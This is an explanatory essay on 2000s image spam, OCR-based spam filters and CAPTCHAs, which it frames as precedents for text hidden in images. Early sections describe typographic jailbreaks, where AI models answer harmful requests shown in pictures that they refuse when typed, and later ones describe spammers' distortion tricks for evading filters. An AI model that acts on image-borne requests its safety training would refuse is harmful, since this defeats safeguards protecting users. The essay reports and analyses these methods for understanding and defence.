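# Image spam and CAPTCHAs as precedents for text hidden in images

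## Text stored as an image, and who can read it

A computer can store a written message as a list of character codes or as a picture of the words. The two can look identical on a screen, but software treats them differently, and people have exploited the difference for about twenty years. In the mid-2000s, senders of junk email put their sales pitches into pictures, known as image spam, because most spam filters could only examine text. Websites at the time also asked visitors to type out distorted letters, a test called a CAPTCHA that people were expected to pass and programs to fail. More recently, researchers have found that AI models sometimes answer a harmful request when it appears as text in a picture, even though they refuse the same request when it is typed. This is called a typographic jailbreak.

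These contests are easier to follow if you know how machines store, filter and read text. The example throughout will be "hot stock tip", a phrase that might have opened a junk email of the time.

### Character codes and pixels

When someone types "hot stock tip" into an email, the computer stores thirteen numbers, one for each letter and space. The numbers come from a shared table called ASCII, which Cerf (1969) proposed in *ASCII format for Network Interchange* as the common code for traffic between networked computers. In that table "h" is 104, "o" is 111, "t" is 116 and a space is 32, so "hot" is stored as 104, 111, 116 whatever its font, size or colour on the screen. To check whether a message contains "stock", a program only has to look for 115, 116, 111, 99, 107 in a row.

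Suppose the sender instead attaches a screenshot of the same three words. A picture 200 pixels wide and 40 high has 8,000 pixels, and a colour picture records three numbers for each (how much red, green and blue), making 24,000 numbers. None of them stands for a letter. The "k" in "stock" is a patch where some pixels are darker than their neighbours. If the sender changes the font or shifts the word slightly to the right, most of the numbers in that patch change, although anyone would still call it a "k". Email programs convert attachments into long strings of letters and digits for transport, but those strings encode picture data, so the word "stock" does not appear in them except by chance.

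### What a text filter looks for

The simplest spam filter is a list of suspicious words. The programmer Paul Graham, whose essay helped popularise a more refined method, reported that looking for the single word "click" would catch 79.7% of the spam in his collection, but would also block 1.2% of his legitimate mail. These wrongly blocked messages, called false positives, make word lists hard to tighten, because most people would much rather delete some spam than lose a letter from a friend.

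The refinement, which Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, set out in detail, was to let the filter work out the suspicious words for itself. The filter counts how often each word turns up in a pile of spam and in a pile of legitimate mail, and gives the word a probability. Graham used "cash" as an illustration. If it occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam emails and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones, its spam probability is

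(200/1000) / (200/1000 + 3/500) = 0.971.

When a new email comes in, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction, and combines them:

P = (p₁p₂…p₁₅) / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)).

Under this formula, just two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 give a combined probability of 0.9997, and Graham's filter treated anything above 0.9 as spam. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam emails in 1,000, with no false positives.

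Such a filter can look up the words "hot stock tip" when they appear in the body of an email, but not when they appear in a picture. It then calculates its result only from the rest of the email, much of which the sender controls. Words that are rare in spam, such as "though" or "tonight", lower the result, so a paragraph of harmless chatter beneath the picture may be enough to get the email through, even though the filter has scored the chatter correctly.

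More sophisticated statistical methods don't help, because they too need text in digital form. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, reviewed the filtering techniques of the time and pointed out that this was true of every one that analysed an email's content. They also suggested treating the typed words and the pictured words as two codings of one message. On that view, the obvious remedy is to convert the picture back into characters and pass them to the filter.

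### Turning pixels back into characters

Optical character recognition (OCR) software does this conversion. Tesseract, a free OCR program that began at Hewlett-Packard in the 1980s, is a good example because its workings are public and spam filters of the 2000s could use it. Smith's *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* describes its stages.

Before software can read text in an image, it has to separate the text from the background. The OCR program Tesseract works from a pure black-and-white image, so an earlier step must decide whether each pixel belongs to a letter. This is easy with black type on a white page, where every pixel darker than a middle grey can be counted as part of a letter.

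Tesseract then looks for characters by tracing the outline of every connected patch of ink. A clean picture of "hot stock tip" gives twelve patches for eleven letters, because the dot of the "i" is separate, and Tesseract has to join the dot to its stem. It groups the patches into lines and uses the gaps between them to find the words. If the "c" and the "k" touch, as letters in real print sometimes do, Tesseract tries cutting the combined patch where its outline bends inwards, and keeps a cut only if the pieces look more like letters than the whole did. If a letter is broken, it tries joining the fragments in different combinations.

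Finally, the software matches each shape to a letter. Tesseract breaks each shape's outline into 50 to 100 short strokes and compares these with stored patterns for each letter, then takes into account whether the resulting string is a word in its dictionary.

Small errors at these stages have large effects on a filter that looks for whole words. If an OCR program reads each letter correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five letters of "stock" right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A filter looking for "stock" won't match a misreading such as "stoek".

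This gives a sender an incentive to distort the picture. In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) tested distorted pictures against an OCR add-on for SpamAssassin, a widely used free spam filter. The add-on ran the OCR program gocr and searched its output for keywords such as "stock". The researchers attached a clean picture of spam text to 1,779 real spam emails, and the add-on caught every one. They then distorted the picture in ways they had seen in real spam, while keeping it readable to a person. The add-on caught none of the emails when they used random colours at full strength in both the letters and the background, or when they cut through the letters with thin lines in the background colour. It still caught about 66% when they shifted the letters up and down over a patchwork of coloured shapes.

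The results fit the stages fairly well. Random colours leave no shade of grey that separates ink from background, and a sliced letter no longer forms a single patch, but a letter that sits a little too high keeps its shape.

### How a vision-language model takes in an image

Today's leading AI chatbots are vision-language models, which accept images and text as input and answer in text. They can read "hot stock tip" from a screenshot without a separate OCR program. Most share a three-part design, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025).

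An image encoder E cuts the picture x into small patches and turns each patch into a long list of numbers that describes what is in it. The result is V = E(x), with one row for each patch. A connector P then translates these rows into the format that the language model uses for words, giving Z = P(V), whose rows have the same length as the model's representations of words. The language model receives the translated patches and the user's typed question q as one sequence, [Z ; emb(q)], and produces the answer. Here emb(q) is the question in the same format, and the semicolon means that it follows the patches. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) both describe this process formally, in slightly different notation.

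The system can respond to a word in a picture, such as "stock", without ever writing out its letters, so there may be no transcript to search.

Current evidence suggests that models read text in images more robustly when they work directly from the picture than from a transcript. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models with questions about pictures of text, such as receipts, documents and handwriting, then repeated the questions with the pictures blurred, warped, colour-shifted or covered in artificial snow. Google's Gemini 3 Flash kept 98.6% of its accuracy on average, and 92% under the worst distortion. With extended reasoning switched on, it answered 79% of questions correctly from the clean pictures, but only 65% from text extracted by an OCR program. The comparison used a single OCR program, so a better one might narrow the difference.

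However, a model may respond differently to the same sentence depending on whether it is typed or shown in a picture, even if it has read every word. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems as typed text and as pictures. On school mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94% with typed text and 31% with pictures. It could read the pictures, because it scored 95% when it first transcribed them and then worked from its own transcripts. Given a picture, most of the models tended to skip the step-by-step working that they did for typed text. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.2 scored no worse with pictures on those problems.

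That is awkward for safety training, in which developers use example answers and human ratings to train a model further so that it avoids giving harmful help. The model is meant to refuse forbidden requests, and typographic jailbreaks are a way of getting round that refusal. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to study them.

### Sender, gatekeeper and intended reader

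Three roles recur in these contests. The sender puts text into a picture. The gatekeeper is the program or test that decides whether a message, a user or a request gets through. The intended reader is whoever the sender wants to understand the text.

With image spam, the spammer is the sender, the filter is the gatekeeper, and the person who opens the email is the intended reader. In a typographic jailbreak, the intended reader is an AI model, and the gatekeeper may be a separate filter or the model's own safety training. With a CAPTCHA, the website both sends the image and runs the test, which is designed so that human visitors can read the letters and programs fail.

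Each case depends on the reading gap, the difference between what two readers can extract from the same picture. A spammer needs the recipient to read more than the filter does. This limits how far the spammer can distort the image, because a picture of "hot stock tip" won't sell any stock if no customer can read it. Graham chose to filter on content because he reasoned that spammers can get around almost anything else, but "they have to deliver their message".

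Here is who can read the example in each form:

| Form of "hot stock tip" | Text filter | OCR add-on, 2007 | Person | Vision-language model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Clean picture | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distorted picture | No | Often not | Yes | Usually, if the distortion is ordinary blur or warping |

The last column needs qualifying because Cheng and colleagues tested the kinds of damage that pictures might suffer by accident, and someone trying to hide text from a machine can use more effective methods. In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a working content-moderation system. People had blended web addresses, contact details and slogans into the broad shapes of these pictures, so that viewers could read the words by squinting or stepping back.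 On a scale where 100 is a perfect transcription, human participants scored 98.6. Four leading AI models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 8 and 24, and sometimes reported that a picture contained no text.

That is a gap of at least 74 points in late 2026 between people and machines that easily read ordinary documents, but it could be narrowed. A small open model scored 26.5 on the same pictures, and 59 when the researchers also gave it a shrunken copy of each one, which blurs fine detail much as squinting does. After the researchers trained the model on examples of this kind of text, it scored 88.6 from the original pictures alone, ten points below human readers.

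People have long built defences on the gap between human and machine reading. In *PessimalPrint*, Baird, Coates and Fateman (2003) proposed using pictures of deliberately bad print to tell people from programs, exploiting "the gap in ability between human and machine vision systems". They showed that people could read the pictures and that several of the best OCR programs of the day could not. Because machine reading had improved so slowly for decades, they expected the test to hold for many years. A spam filter that examines only typed text is in a weaker position still, because it cannot read any text sent as a picture.

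## How spammers turned messages into images

Spammers were exploiting that weakness by January 2003, but few did so until 2006. An email is image spam if deleting the picture would also delete the sales pitch. A shop's newsletter with a photograph of some shoes is not image spam, and neither is a fraudulent email with a bank's logo above a typed request to click on a link, because a text filter can still read the message in both cases.

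### From a single picture to scattered pixels

Graham-Cumming's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes the spammers' tricks in the order they appeared, drawing on his catalogue, the Spammers' Compendium. Its first entry, from January 2003, was an email consisting of one picture of the sales pitch. This defeated filters that looked for suspicious words, and because the picture was clean, recipients could read it as easily as text.

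At first, these emails contained only an instruction to fetch the picture from a website. Email programs such as Thunderbird and Outlook Express then began to block remote pictures by default, so spammers attached the pictures instead, which meant that every message had to carry the full image data.

Spammers innovated little further until January 2006, when they began typing most of the message and replacing single letters with tiny pictures of them. In one example, the "m" in "Ambien" and the "o" in "Propecia" were images. A filter looking for either drug name would not find it, but the recipient saw a normal word, perhaps with one letter slightly out of line. The trick would also have hindered simple OCR, since each picture held only one letter.

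Later that month, spammers started cutting a picture into rectangles and using HTML, the formatting code behind web pages and many emails, to reassemble them on the recipient's screen. For example, a spammer might cut a picture of the words "hot stock tip" in half horizontally. Software that opens each attachment separately finds the tops of the letters in one file and the bottoms in the other, but the recipient sees the whole phrase.

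Graham-Cumming thought this trick might be aimed at OCR. Cutting the picture in random places also helps against a simpler check, in which the filter computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from each image file and compares it with those of known spam. Changing even one pixel normally changes the fingerprint, so new cuts give every email a new set of fingerprints.

In May 2006, the Taipei Times reported that spammers had repeatedly altered their pictures that spring to get past the filtering company MessageLabs. MessageLabs had blocked a series of stock-tip pictures by their fingerprints. The spammers soon added what looked like a plain grey border but was made of thousands of tiny dots, arranged differently in every email. When the company wrote software to detect random borders, the spammers replaced them with a few faint coloured dots scattered across the picture, and neither change made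 the text noticeably harder to read.

The measures against OCR were more intrusive. Spammers drew random lines across the text, much like those in Biggio and colleagues' tests, or speckled the background, which also changed the fingerprint. Recipients could still read the text through moderate clutter. Some spammers used fonts that people could barely read, but these seem to have disappeared quickly, and Graham-Cumming assumed this was because the emails didn't sell anything.

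In August 2006, spammers turned to animated GIFs, image files that show several frames in sequence. They put the sales pitch in one frame and random noise in the others, hoping that the filter would examine the wrong one. The noise appeared for a fraction of a second, whereas the pitch might stay on screen for ten minutes, so the recipient noticed a flicker at most. One version flashed the word "BUY" for a hundredth of a second. A filter could get around the trick by picking out the frame that stayed up longest.

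Spammers responded by splitting the message across frames. They put one strip of the picture in each frame and left the rest transparent, so the strips built up into a complete image. The most extreme version assigned each pixel at random to one of two frames. Neither a person nor a machine could read either frame alone, but the recipient saw them combined and read the text normally. The developers of SpamAssassin's OCR add-on soon reported that their software could merge the frames and read the text.

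These tricks exploited two weaknesses in filters. Lines, speckles and odd fonts made the letters harder to recognise, for recipients as well as filters. Cutting up or animating the picture left the letters intact, and relied on the filter failing to put the image together as an email program would. Recipients could still read these images with almost no extra effort, but a filter could undo the tricks without getting any better at recognising letters. Graham-Cumming also warned that a filter might identify spam by looking for the tricks themselves.

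### How common it was

Estimates of image spam's share of all spam in 2006 range from 0.6% to 65%. Most came from companies that sold spam filters. One of them, IronPort, put the share at less than 1% in June 2005 and more than 12% in June 2006, according to Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm*. Total spam rose from 30 billion to 55 billion messages a day over the same year, so these figures imply that the number of image spam emails grew more than twentyfold.

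According to Graham-Cumming, IronPort put image spam at 16% of spam in June 2006. By late July the company was citing 21%, United Press International reported in *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006). The share was rising so quickly that a few weeks might account for the difference, but none of these reports explained how IronPort counted.

The 65% was an estimate for the end of 2006 from another security company, McAfee. iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* (2007) reported it alongside IronPort's figure of about a third for January 2007. The lower figure has more support. Kaspersky, which also sold filters, counted 33% that January in Securelist's *Spam Evolution*, and IBM later estimated that winter's share at over 40%.

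| Date | Who counted | Image spam as a share of all spam |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | IronPort | About 1% |
| October 2005 | IronPort | 5% |
| Start of 2006 | McAfee | 30% |
| June 2006 | IronPort | 12% or 16% |
| June 2006 | A hosting firm | 0.6% |
| Autumn 2006 | Sophos | 40% on some days |
| End of 2006 | McAfee | 65% |
| Winter 2006–07 | IBM | Over 40% |
| January 2007 | IronPort and Kaspersky | 33% |
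| June 2007 | IronPort | About 20% |
| June 2007 | Kaspersky | 18.8% |

The hosting firm's figure comes from *Imaged spam* (Hovland, 2006), a mailing list message, and covers only spam that the firm's systems had rejected. The count therefore leaves out any image spam that got through, and IronPort estimated that 78% of image spam got past older filters. Hovland did not know whether the firm's figure was typical.

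Other differences come from what each company measured. Some spam collections come from honeypots, which are email addresses set up only to attract junk, so the results depend on which spammers have found them. The filtering company Cloudmark said images made up half of the spam in its honeypot in mid-2006. Figures from busy days can also be misleading. Graham-Cumming heard from one large anti-spam provider that images sometimes reached 95% of a day's spam, but 20–40% was typical. IBM counted any spam with an image attached, which would include some emails with a logo and a typed message.

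Vendors also had an incentive to publicise high figures, since a threat that beat older filters gave customers a good reason to buy newer ones. I trust the trend more than any single number. The companies agree that image spam grew rapidly during 2006, and at its peak three of them counted it as between a third and a half of all spam.

### Why stock tips suited pictures

IronPort said that most image spam in mid-2006 promoted shares. In this fraud, known as pump and dump, a fraudster buys cheap shares in an obscure company, uses spam to persuade other people to buy, and sells after the price rises. The emails that MessageLabs caught promoted companies such as GroFeed, at ten cents a share.

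A seller of pills needs the recipient to reach a website, so the email usually contains a web address, which a filter can compare with a list of known spam sites. A stock tip doesn't need a web address, because the recipient only has to remember the company's name and place an order with an ordinary broker. The picture can therefore hold all the information the recipient needs.

The drawback of images was their size. McAfee estimated that image spam was typically three to four times as large as text spam, while IronPort said it was more than seven times as large. Spammers rarely paid for the extra bandwidth, because they sent much of their mail through botnets, networks of computers they had secretly infected. But a botnet can send only so much data in a day, so spammers could send fewer messages when each one was larger.

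A simple formula shows when the exchange was worthwhile:

profit = N × d × r × v − C

Here N is the number of messages sent, d is the share delivered to inboxes, r is the share of delivered messages that people read, v is the average return per message read, and C is the cost of the campaign.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a botnet can send 600 gigabytes a day, enough for 100 million text messages of 6 kilobytes or 25 million image messages of 24 kilobytes. Each message that someone reads earns the spammer an average of one cent, and the campaign costs $500.

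| Message | Sent | Delivered | Read | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 million | 2% | 10% | $1,500 |
| Clear image, older filters | 25 million | 20% | 10% | $4,500 |
| Image in a barely legible font | 25 million | 20% | 4% | $1,500 |
| Clear image, better filters | 25 million | 5% | 10% | $750 |

Because the images are four times as large as text, they have to reach inboxes more than four times as often to be worth sending, which in this example means a delivery rate above 8%. If they were seven times as large, the rate would have to be above 14%. Filters could therefore make spammers give up on images without catching every one. Illegible fonts were a poor answer because they removed the whole advantage of images, even though just as many emails arrived (third row).

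### The collapse in 2007 and 2008

Image spam began to decline early in 2007. By June, IronPort's estimate had fallen to about 20%, from 33% two months earlier, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007).

IBM gave conflicting dates for the end of image spam. In early 2014, IBM wrote that it had almost completely stopped by the summer of 2007. But ITBusiness.ca (2008), citing IBM researchers, reported that its share had fallen gradually, from around 50% in early 2007 to nearly zero in the second quarter of 2008. The slower decline fits better with the June 2007 counts from Kaspersky and IronPort.

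Spammers mostly switched to short emails with a link to a website that carried the sales pitch. IBM's researchers found that such emails rose from 60% of spam in early 2007 to around 90% in the second quarter of 2008. The average spam email, which had grown from 6 to more than 10 kilobytes during the image boom, shrank to less than 4.

Kaspersky's main explanation was that filters had become good at catching image attachments. Kaspersky had an interest in saying so because it sold such filters, but the spammers' behaviour supports the explanation. In the first half of 2007, they moved their pictures to free image-hosting sites or put them inside PDF files, where many filters did not look. They would have had little reason to do this if ordinary attachments were still getting through.

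Graham-Cumming reported in November 2006 that existing techniques were already working against image spam, but its share still seems to have peaked a few months later. Perhaps many organisations were slow to install the newer filters.

The move to PDF files accounts for only part of the decline. Recipients had to open the attachment to see the message, so fewer people probably read it. By the middle of 2007, Kaspersky already expected PDF spam to fade. IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* listed both PDF and image spam among the complicated formats that declined from the end of 2007.

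Bandwidth can't explain the timing either, because pictures were just as large when spammers adopted them. It does help explain why spammers chose short links once pictures had lost their advantage. By July 2012, however, IBM (2012) was seeing spam of around 700 kilobytes, padded with useless formatting code, and suggested that faster internet connections had made spammers less concerned about size.

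The remaining explanation is that stock fraud became less attractive. Early in 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in more than 30 companies that spammers had promoted. Prince (2007) reported in *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?* that the security company Marshal had seen stock spam fall from 50% of all spam in February to 5% in June. But Sophos put the share at a fairly steady 25%. Its consultant Graham Cluley called the suspensions a minor inconvenience, since fraudsters could choose other shares.

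Kaspersky saw personal finance spam fall from 13.3% of the total in January to 3.7% in June. It suggested that the authorities had put pressure on spammers, that filters had improved, and that gullible recipients had lost interest.

Better filters seem the most likely main cause of the decline in image spam. If action against stock fraud had been the main cause, other advertisers could have kept using images. Yet image spam declined even as drug advertising nearly doubled its share of the spam Kaspersky recorded in the same six months. The loss of stock scams, which images had suited unusually well, seems to have added to the decline.

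Image spam returned from time to time. IBM recorded weekly peaks of 13.5% in October 2008 and 13% in April 2009. SC Media's *Image spam spikes* reported a figure of almost 22% from IBM's researchers during one revival, which may be higher because they measured over a shorter period. Those emails mainly advertised drugs, because stock scams had become less lucrative.

Image spam appeared to revive again in late November 2011, after two years in which it had made up less than 1% of spam on most days. The wave lasted until the end of March 2012 and at times exceeded 8% of spam. However, IBM found that most of the pictures were logos of real companies, in emails whose typed text urged people to click on a malicious link. Text filters could scan that text, so most of this wave was not image spam in the strict sense.

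A more genuine revival of image spam came in December 2013. Spammers advertising medical products used each picture unaltered for six days on average, even though filters could have blocked it with just a fingerprint. IBM wondered whether the spammers were counting on filters being unprepared after such a long gap. Cobb (2015), also writing for IBM, explained that security products often drop old signatures and rules to save memory or run faster, which lets old attacks work again.

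### QR codes

The current practice most similar to image spam is phishing with QR codes, the square patterns that phone cameras can turn into web addresses. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information. Putting the web address in a QR code hides it from filters that only scan text. It also moves the victim to a phone, which an employer's security software may not cover.

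Microsoft detected 7.6 million QR code phishing attacks in January 2026 and 18.7 million in March. By June the number had fallen to 8.3 million, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). That was about 0.35% of the 2.4 billion phishing emails it detected that month, so QR codes are far less dominant than image spam was at its height.

As in 2007, the cause of the decline is not entirely clear. In early March, Microsoft and its partners had disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. The share of QR-code campaigns leading to Tycoon2FA sites then fell from 20% in March to 14% in June. If the same percentages apply to individual emails, the service directly accounts for only about a quarter of the drop. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reported that QR-code phishing declined again between July and September, even though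 email phishing as a whole rose sharply at the end of that period.

Unlike the text in image spam, a QR code is unreadable to people, so a phone has to decode it for the recipient. Filters can decode QR codes too, if they find them. In June 2026, 98% of the QR code attacks that Microsoft detected had the code inside a PDF or Word attachment, and almost none had it in the body of the email.

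## Filters that read the image with OCR

A small SpamAssassin add-on was already running OCR on images and crudely filtering the extracted text when Fumera, Pillai and Roli studied the approach in 2006. To their knowledge, nobody had yet published research on it.

### Treating the picture as more text

Fumera and colleagues used a support vector machine, a type of classifier that learns from labelled examples. In the simple form they chose, it gives each word a weight and scores an email by adding up

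f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Here xᵢ is the share of the email's words that are word i, wᵢ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Words typical of spam raise the score, and words typical of legitimate mail lower it. The filter blocks an email if its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more spam through.

The researchers trained the classifier on typed text alone to keep OCR misreadings such as "stoek" out of its vocabulary. They tested it on emails with pictures, comparing its results on the typed text, the OCR output, and both together.

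About 21,000 of their spam emails had arrived in their own mailboxes in 2004 and 2005, and another 143,000 came from SpamArchive, a public collection donated by users. For legitimate mail, they used messages from employees of Enron, the energy company. They trained the filter on older emails and tested it on newer ones, since spam changes over time and a random split would have made the filter look better than it was.

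The table shows how much of the spam with pictures the filter missed, using a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

| Text given to the filter | Own mailboxes, 1% false positives allowed | Own mailboxes, 5% allowed | SpamArchive, 1% allowed | SpamArchive, 5% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text only | 36.9% | 7.7% | 30.0% | 4.7% |
| Typed text and OCR output | 25.3% | 3.8% | 25.0% | 2.9% |
| OCR output only | 19.0% | 4.8% | 22.9% | 5.7% |

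Adding the OCR output cut the number of missed spam emails by up to about half. Under the stricter limit, the filter did even better when it ignored the typed text, possibly because padding in that text dilutes the spam words in the picture. If "stock" appears four times in an 80-word picture, it makes up 5% of the words, but if the sender types 320 unrelated words underneath, its share falls to 1%. The smaller differences are less certain because the tests on the researchers' own mail included only 445 emails with pictures.

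The filter caught most of these emails from the typed text alone, because many senders had also typed recognisable spam. OCR would probably have helped more if they had put the whole pitch in the image.

OCR errors had little effect on how much spam the filter missed. Under the stricter limit, it missed 25.3% of the spam in the researchers' own mail using OCR, and 24.6% when they transcribed the pictures by hand. The errors sometimes helped the filter, because some pictures contained financial terms that were also common in Enron's legitimate mail, and misreading those terms removed evidence that the spam was legitimate.

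With the OCR text added, the filter caught another 19.5% of the picture emails in the researchers' own mail under the stricter limit, but missed 3.9% that it had previously caught. Both figures are averages over several vocabulary sizes.

None of the legitimate emails in the study contained pictures, so it could not test whether OCR would cause false positives. Spammers had not yet started to distort their pictures, so the study tested OCR only on clean ones. Fumera and colleagues expected spammers to start distorting them, and suggested that they might borrow techniques from CAPTCHAs.

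### Keywords, near misses and statistics

SpamAssassin adds up points from many separate rules. By default, it treats an email as spam if the total exceeds 5.

The original OCR add-on, by Maarten de Boer, ran the free program gocr on GIF attachments and searched the output for exact spellings of eight terms: "company", "money", "stock", "million", "thousand", "buy", "price" and "don't". Two matches added 3 points to the email's spam score. Biggio and colleagues describe a version in which one match was enough.

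Christian Holler's FuzzyOcr could match listed words even when OCR had misread them. It counted how many letters would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn the OCR output into a listed word, then divided the count by the length of that word. By default, a result of up to 0.3 counted as a match. Apache SpamAssassin's documentation gives the example of "investor", which gocr had read as "IN\lESTOR". FuzzyOcr discarded the backslash, leaving one wrong letter out of eight, or 0.125.

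"Stoek" is also close enough to match "stock", with a difference of 0.2, but so are "stack" and "shock". FuzzyOcr also gave more points for more matches, and in one example from the documentation, a picture with four mentions of drugs scored 6 points. That is enough to block an email without any other rule, so loose matching could block legitimate emails. Holler said that screenshots were the only legitimate pictures likely to cause trouble.

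A third add-on, BayesOCR, followed Fumera and colleagues' method more closely. It passed the extracted text to SpamAssassin's Bayesian classifier, which learns word probabilities much as Graham's filter does.

Readers of Edge's *Fighting image spam* (2006), an article for the Linux news site LWN, disagreed about whether this was better than fuzzy matching. One argued that gocr's mistakes would help a statistical filter. Hardly anyone types "accomplishmems", so the word is strong evidence that the text came from a picture. Holler replied that gocr's mistakes varied with the font, colour and size of the letters, so the filter would mostly learn junk. Fumera and colleagues' results don't settle the argument, because they come from a commercial OCR program run on clean pictures.

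In the same article, Edge reported that spammers had already begun to put a light "snow" of random dots behind their text. FuzzyOcr's developers responded by programming it to remove small specks before running OCR. Edge suspected that spammers were testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them, which was easy because anyone could download it.

### An experiment with distorted pictures

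Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how much protection OCR offered once spammers distorted their images. They chose the add-on that looked for exact keywords because it neither cleaned up images nor corrected misreadings.

They began with 1,779 spam emails they had received between July 2006 and February 2007, when image spam was near its peak, and replaced each picture with one of their own. They distorted these pictures with random colours, shifted letters or thin lines. To set the strength of each distortion, they measured how many words OCR programs got wrong in an 80-word text, about the usual length for image spam. They then made pictures at ten strengths and considered even the strongest readable by people, but they don't describe any test with readers.

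As the first section described, when the distortions were at full strength, the add-on caught about 66% of the pictures with shifted letters and none of the others. Random colours reduced detection rapidly even at low strengths, while shifting the letters reduced it more gradually. With thin lines, detection fell abruptly, but only above 80% of full strength. A spammer could therefore use random colours to evade the add-on without making the picture especially hard to read.

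Yet SpamAssassin as a whole was much harder to evade. Its best configuration combined the Bayesian classifier with online checks, such as whether the sender's address was on a blacklist or whether other users had reported the same message. It still caught roughly 75% to 90% of the emails at full distortion, depending on the technique.

Biggio and colleagues then repeated the test with the pictures that spammers had actually sent, adding 253 emails that contained more than one picture.

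| SpamAssassin configuration | Caught without OCR | Caught with OCR | Recognised by OCR but still let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 31.6% | 41.3% | 9.5% |
| Basic rules and internet checks | 46.2% | 51.4% | 9.4% |
| Basic rules and Bayesian classifier | 70.3% | 78.4% | 0% |
| All of these | 80.8% | 86.8% | 0% |

The OCR add-on recognised only about 25% of the emails as spam, and adding it to the best configuration raised detection by 6 percentage points. Because of the way SpamAssassin adds up points, OCR contributed little to detection, and evading it didn't help spammers much.

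A keyword match adds 3 points to an email's score, and an email needs more than 5 points to count as spam. The match therefore changes the outcome only if the other rules give the email more than 2 points but no more than 5. An email with 3 points from the other rules is blocked only because of the match, one with 6 would be blocked anyway, and one with 1 gets through even though the add-on has read the picture correctly.

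In the best configuration, about three quarters of the emails that OCR recognised already had enough points from other rules to be marked as spam. The remaining quarter accounts for the gain of 6 percentage points. With only the basic rules, more than a third of the emails that OCR recognised still got through, because the rest of the email often earned too few points.

This also limits what a spammer gains by distorting a picture. Random colours can stop the filter from adding 3 points for the image's text, but it can still add points for a blacklisted sender or a suspicious header.

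The gain of 6 percentage points was still worthwhile because it cut the share of image spam that got through from 19.2% to 13.2%, so users would have seen nearly a third less of it.

The researchers tested only spam, so they could not measure false positives. The additive design offers some protection, because the 3 points for suspicious words in a picture can't block an email on their own. But we don't know how often legitimate emails with pictures would have crossed the threshold.

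The other checks also ranked differently in the two experiments. Internet checks clearly outperformed the Bayesian classifier on artificial pictures, but the classifier was far ahead on real ones, even though most of the emails were the same. The paper doesn't explain the reversal.

### Which spammers could afford to distort their text

Dredze, Gevaryahu and Elias-Bachrach (2007), in *Learning Fast Classifiers for Image Spam*, warned that spammers could "design spam as CAPTCHAs against anti-spam systems". Spammers could reuse much of the work of CAPTCHA designers, who had already looked for distortions that people could read and OCR programs could not. Ostrihon and Rajabiun (2007), in *High Speed Image Part Recognition (IPR)*, described spammers using similar distortions, such as unusual fonts, rotated text and visual noise.

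Holler thought the comparison between image spam and CAPTCHAs was misleading, because an advertisement, unlike a CAPTCHA, has to be appealing. People usually make an effort to read a CAPTCHA because they want to get into the website, but the recipient of an emailed stock tip has no such motivation and can delete it.

Biggio and colleagues' results support Dredze's warning as far as reading is concerned, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone would still have bought the shares. Holler's objection suggests that people would stop buying somewhat before the pictures became unreadable.

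Phishers probably can't obscure their text as much as other spammers can, because an email that claims to come from a bank has to look as if a bank sent it, and letters in random colours would look suspicious. Fumera and colleagues made this point, as did Biggio and colleagues, who concluded that OCR would be most useful against phishing. This is plausible, since the add-on caught every clean picture in Biggio and colleagues' test, but they did not test phishing emails separately.

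### The cost of reading every picture

Even when OCR worked, it was slow. De Boer warned users that gocr "can take up quite a bit of resources". Rajabiun, of the anti-spam company COMDOM, called computing power the most pressing problem of image spam and reported that many network administrators had restricted emails with pictures. COMDOM had an interest in stressing the problem because it was promoting a method it said was 10 to 50 times faster than commercial OCR.

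In their presentation, Ostrihon and Rajabiun compare OCR, which takes seconds per image, with the kind of filter Dredze and colleagues had developed, which classifies an image in 3 to 4 milliseconds without reading its text. If an email provider received a million images a day, OCR at two seconds each would keep 23 processors busy around the clock, while the faster filter would need one processor for about an hour.

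The usual solution was to run OCR last. Fumera and colleagues proposed using it only when simpler checks could not decide, and Biggio and colleagues later recommended a similar design. In their test on real pictures, the other rules caught 80.8% of the spam, so such a filter would have needed OCR for only about a fifth of the spam. The filter would also have had to run OCR on legitimate pictures, unless another rule had already cleared the email.

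FuzzyOcr used several such shortcuts. It could skip OCR if an email already had enough spam points, and it stored the features of known spam pictures to avoid reading them again. Holler said this alone dealt with up to 40% of image spam. The feature list in Mennucc1's *fuzzyocr for Debian* (2008) also includes a time limit for the OCR program, to stop an attacker from tying up the mail server with pictures that were slow to process.

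FuzzyOcr has had no maintainer since June 2009, but SpamAssassin still offers OCR through ExtractText, a more general plug-in that extracts text from attached documents. Danami, which sells email filtering software, explains how to set it up to read images with Tesseract. According to SpamAssassin's documentation, the plug-in also adds headers about the extraction, which the Bayesian classifier can use as evidence.

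### How machine reading became cheap

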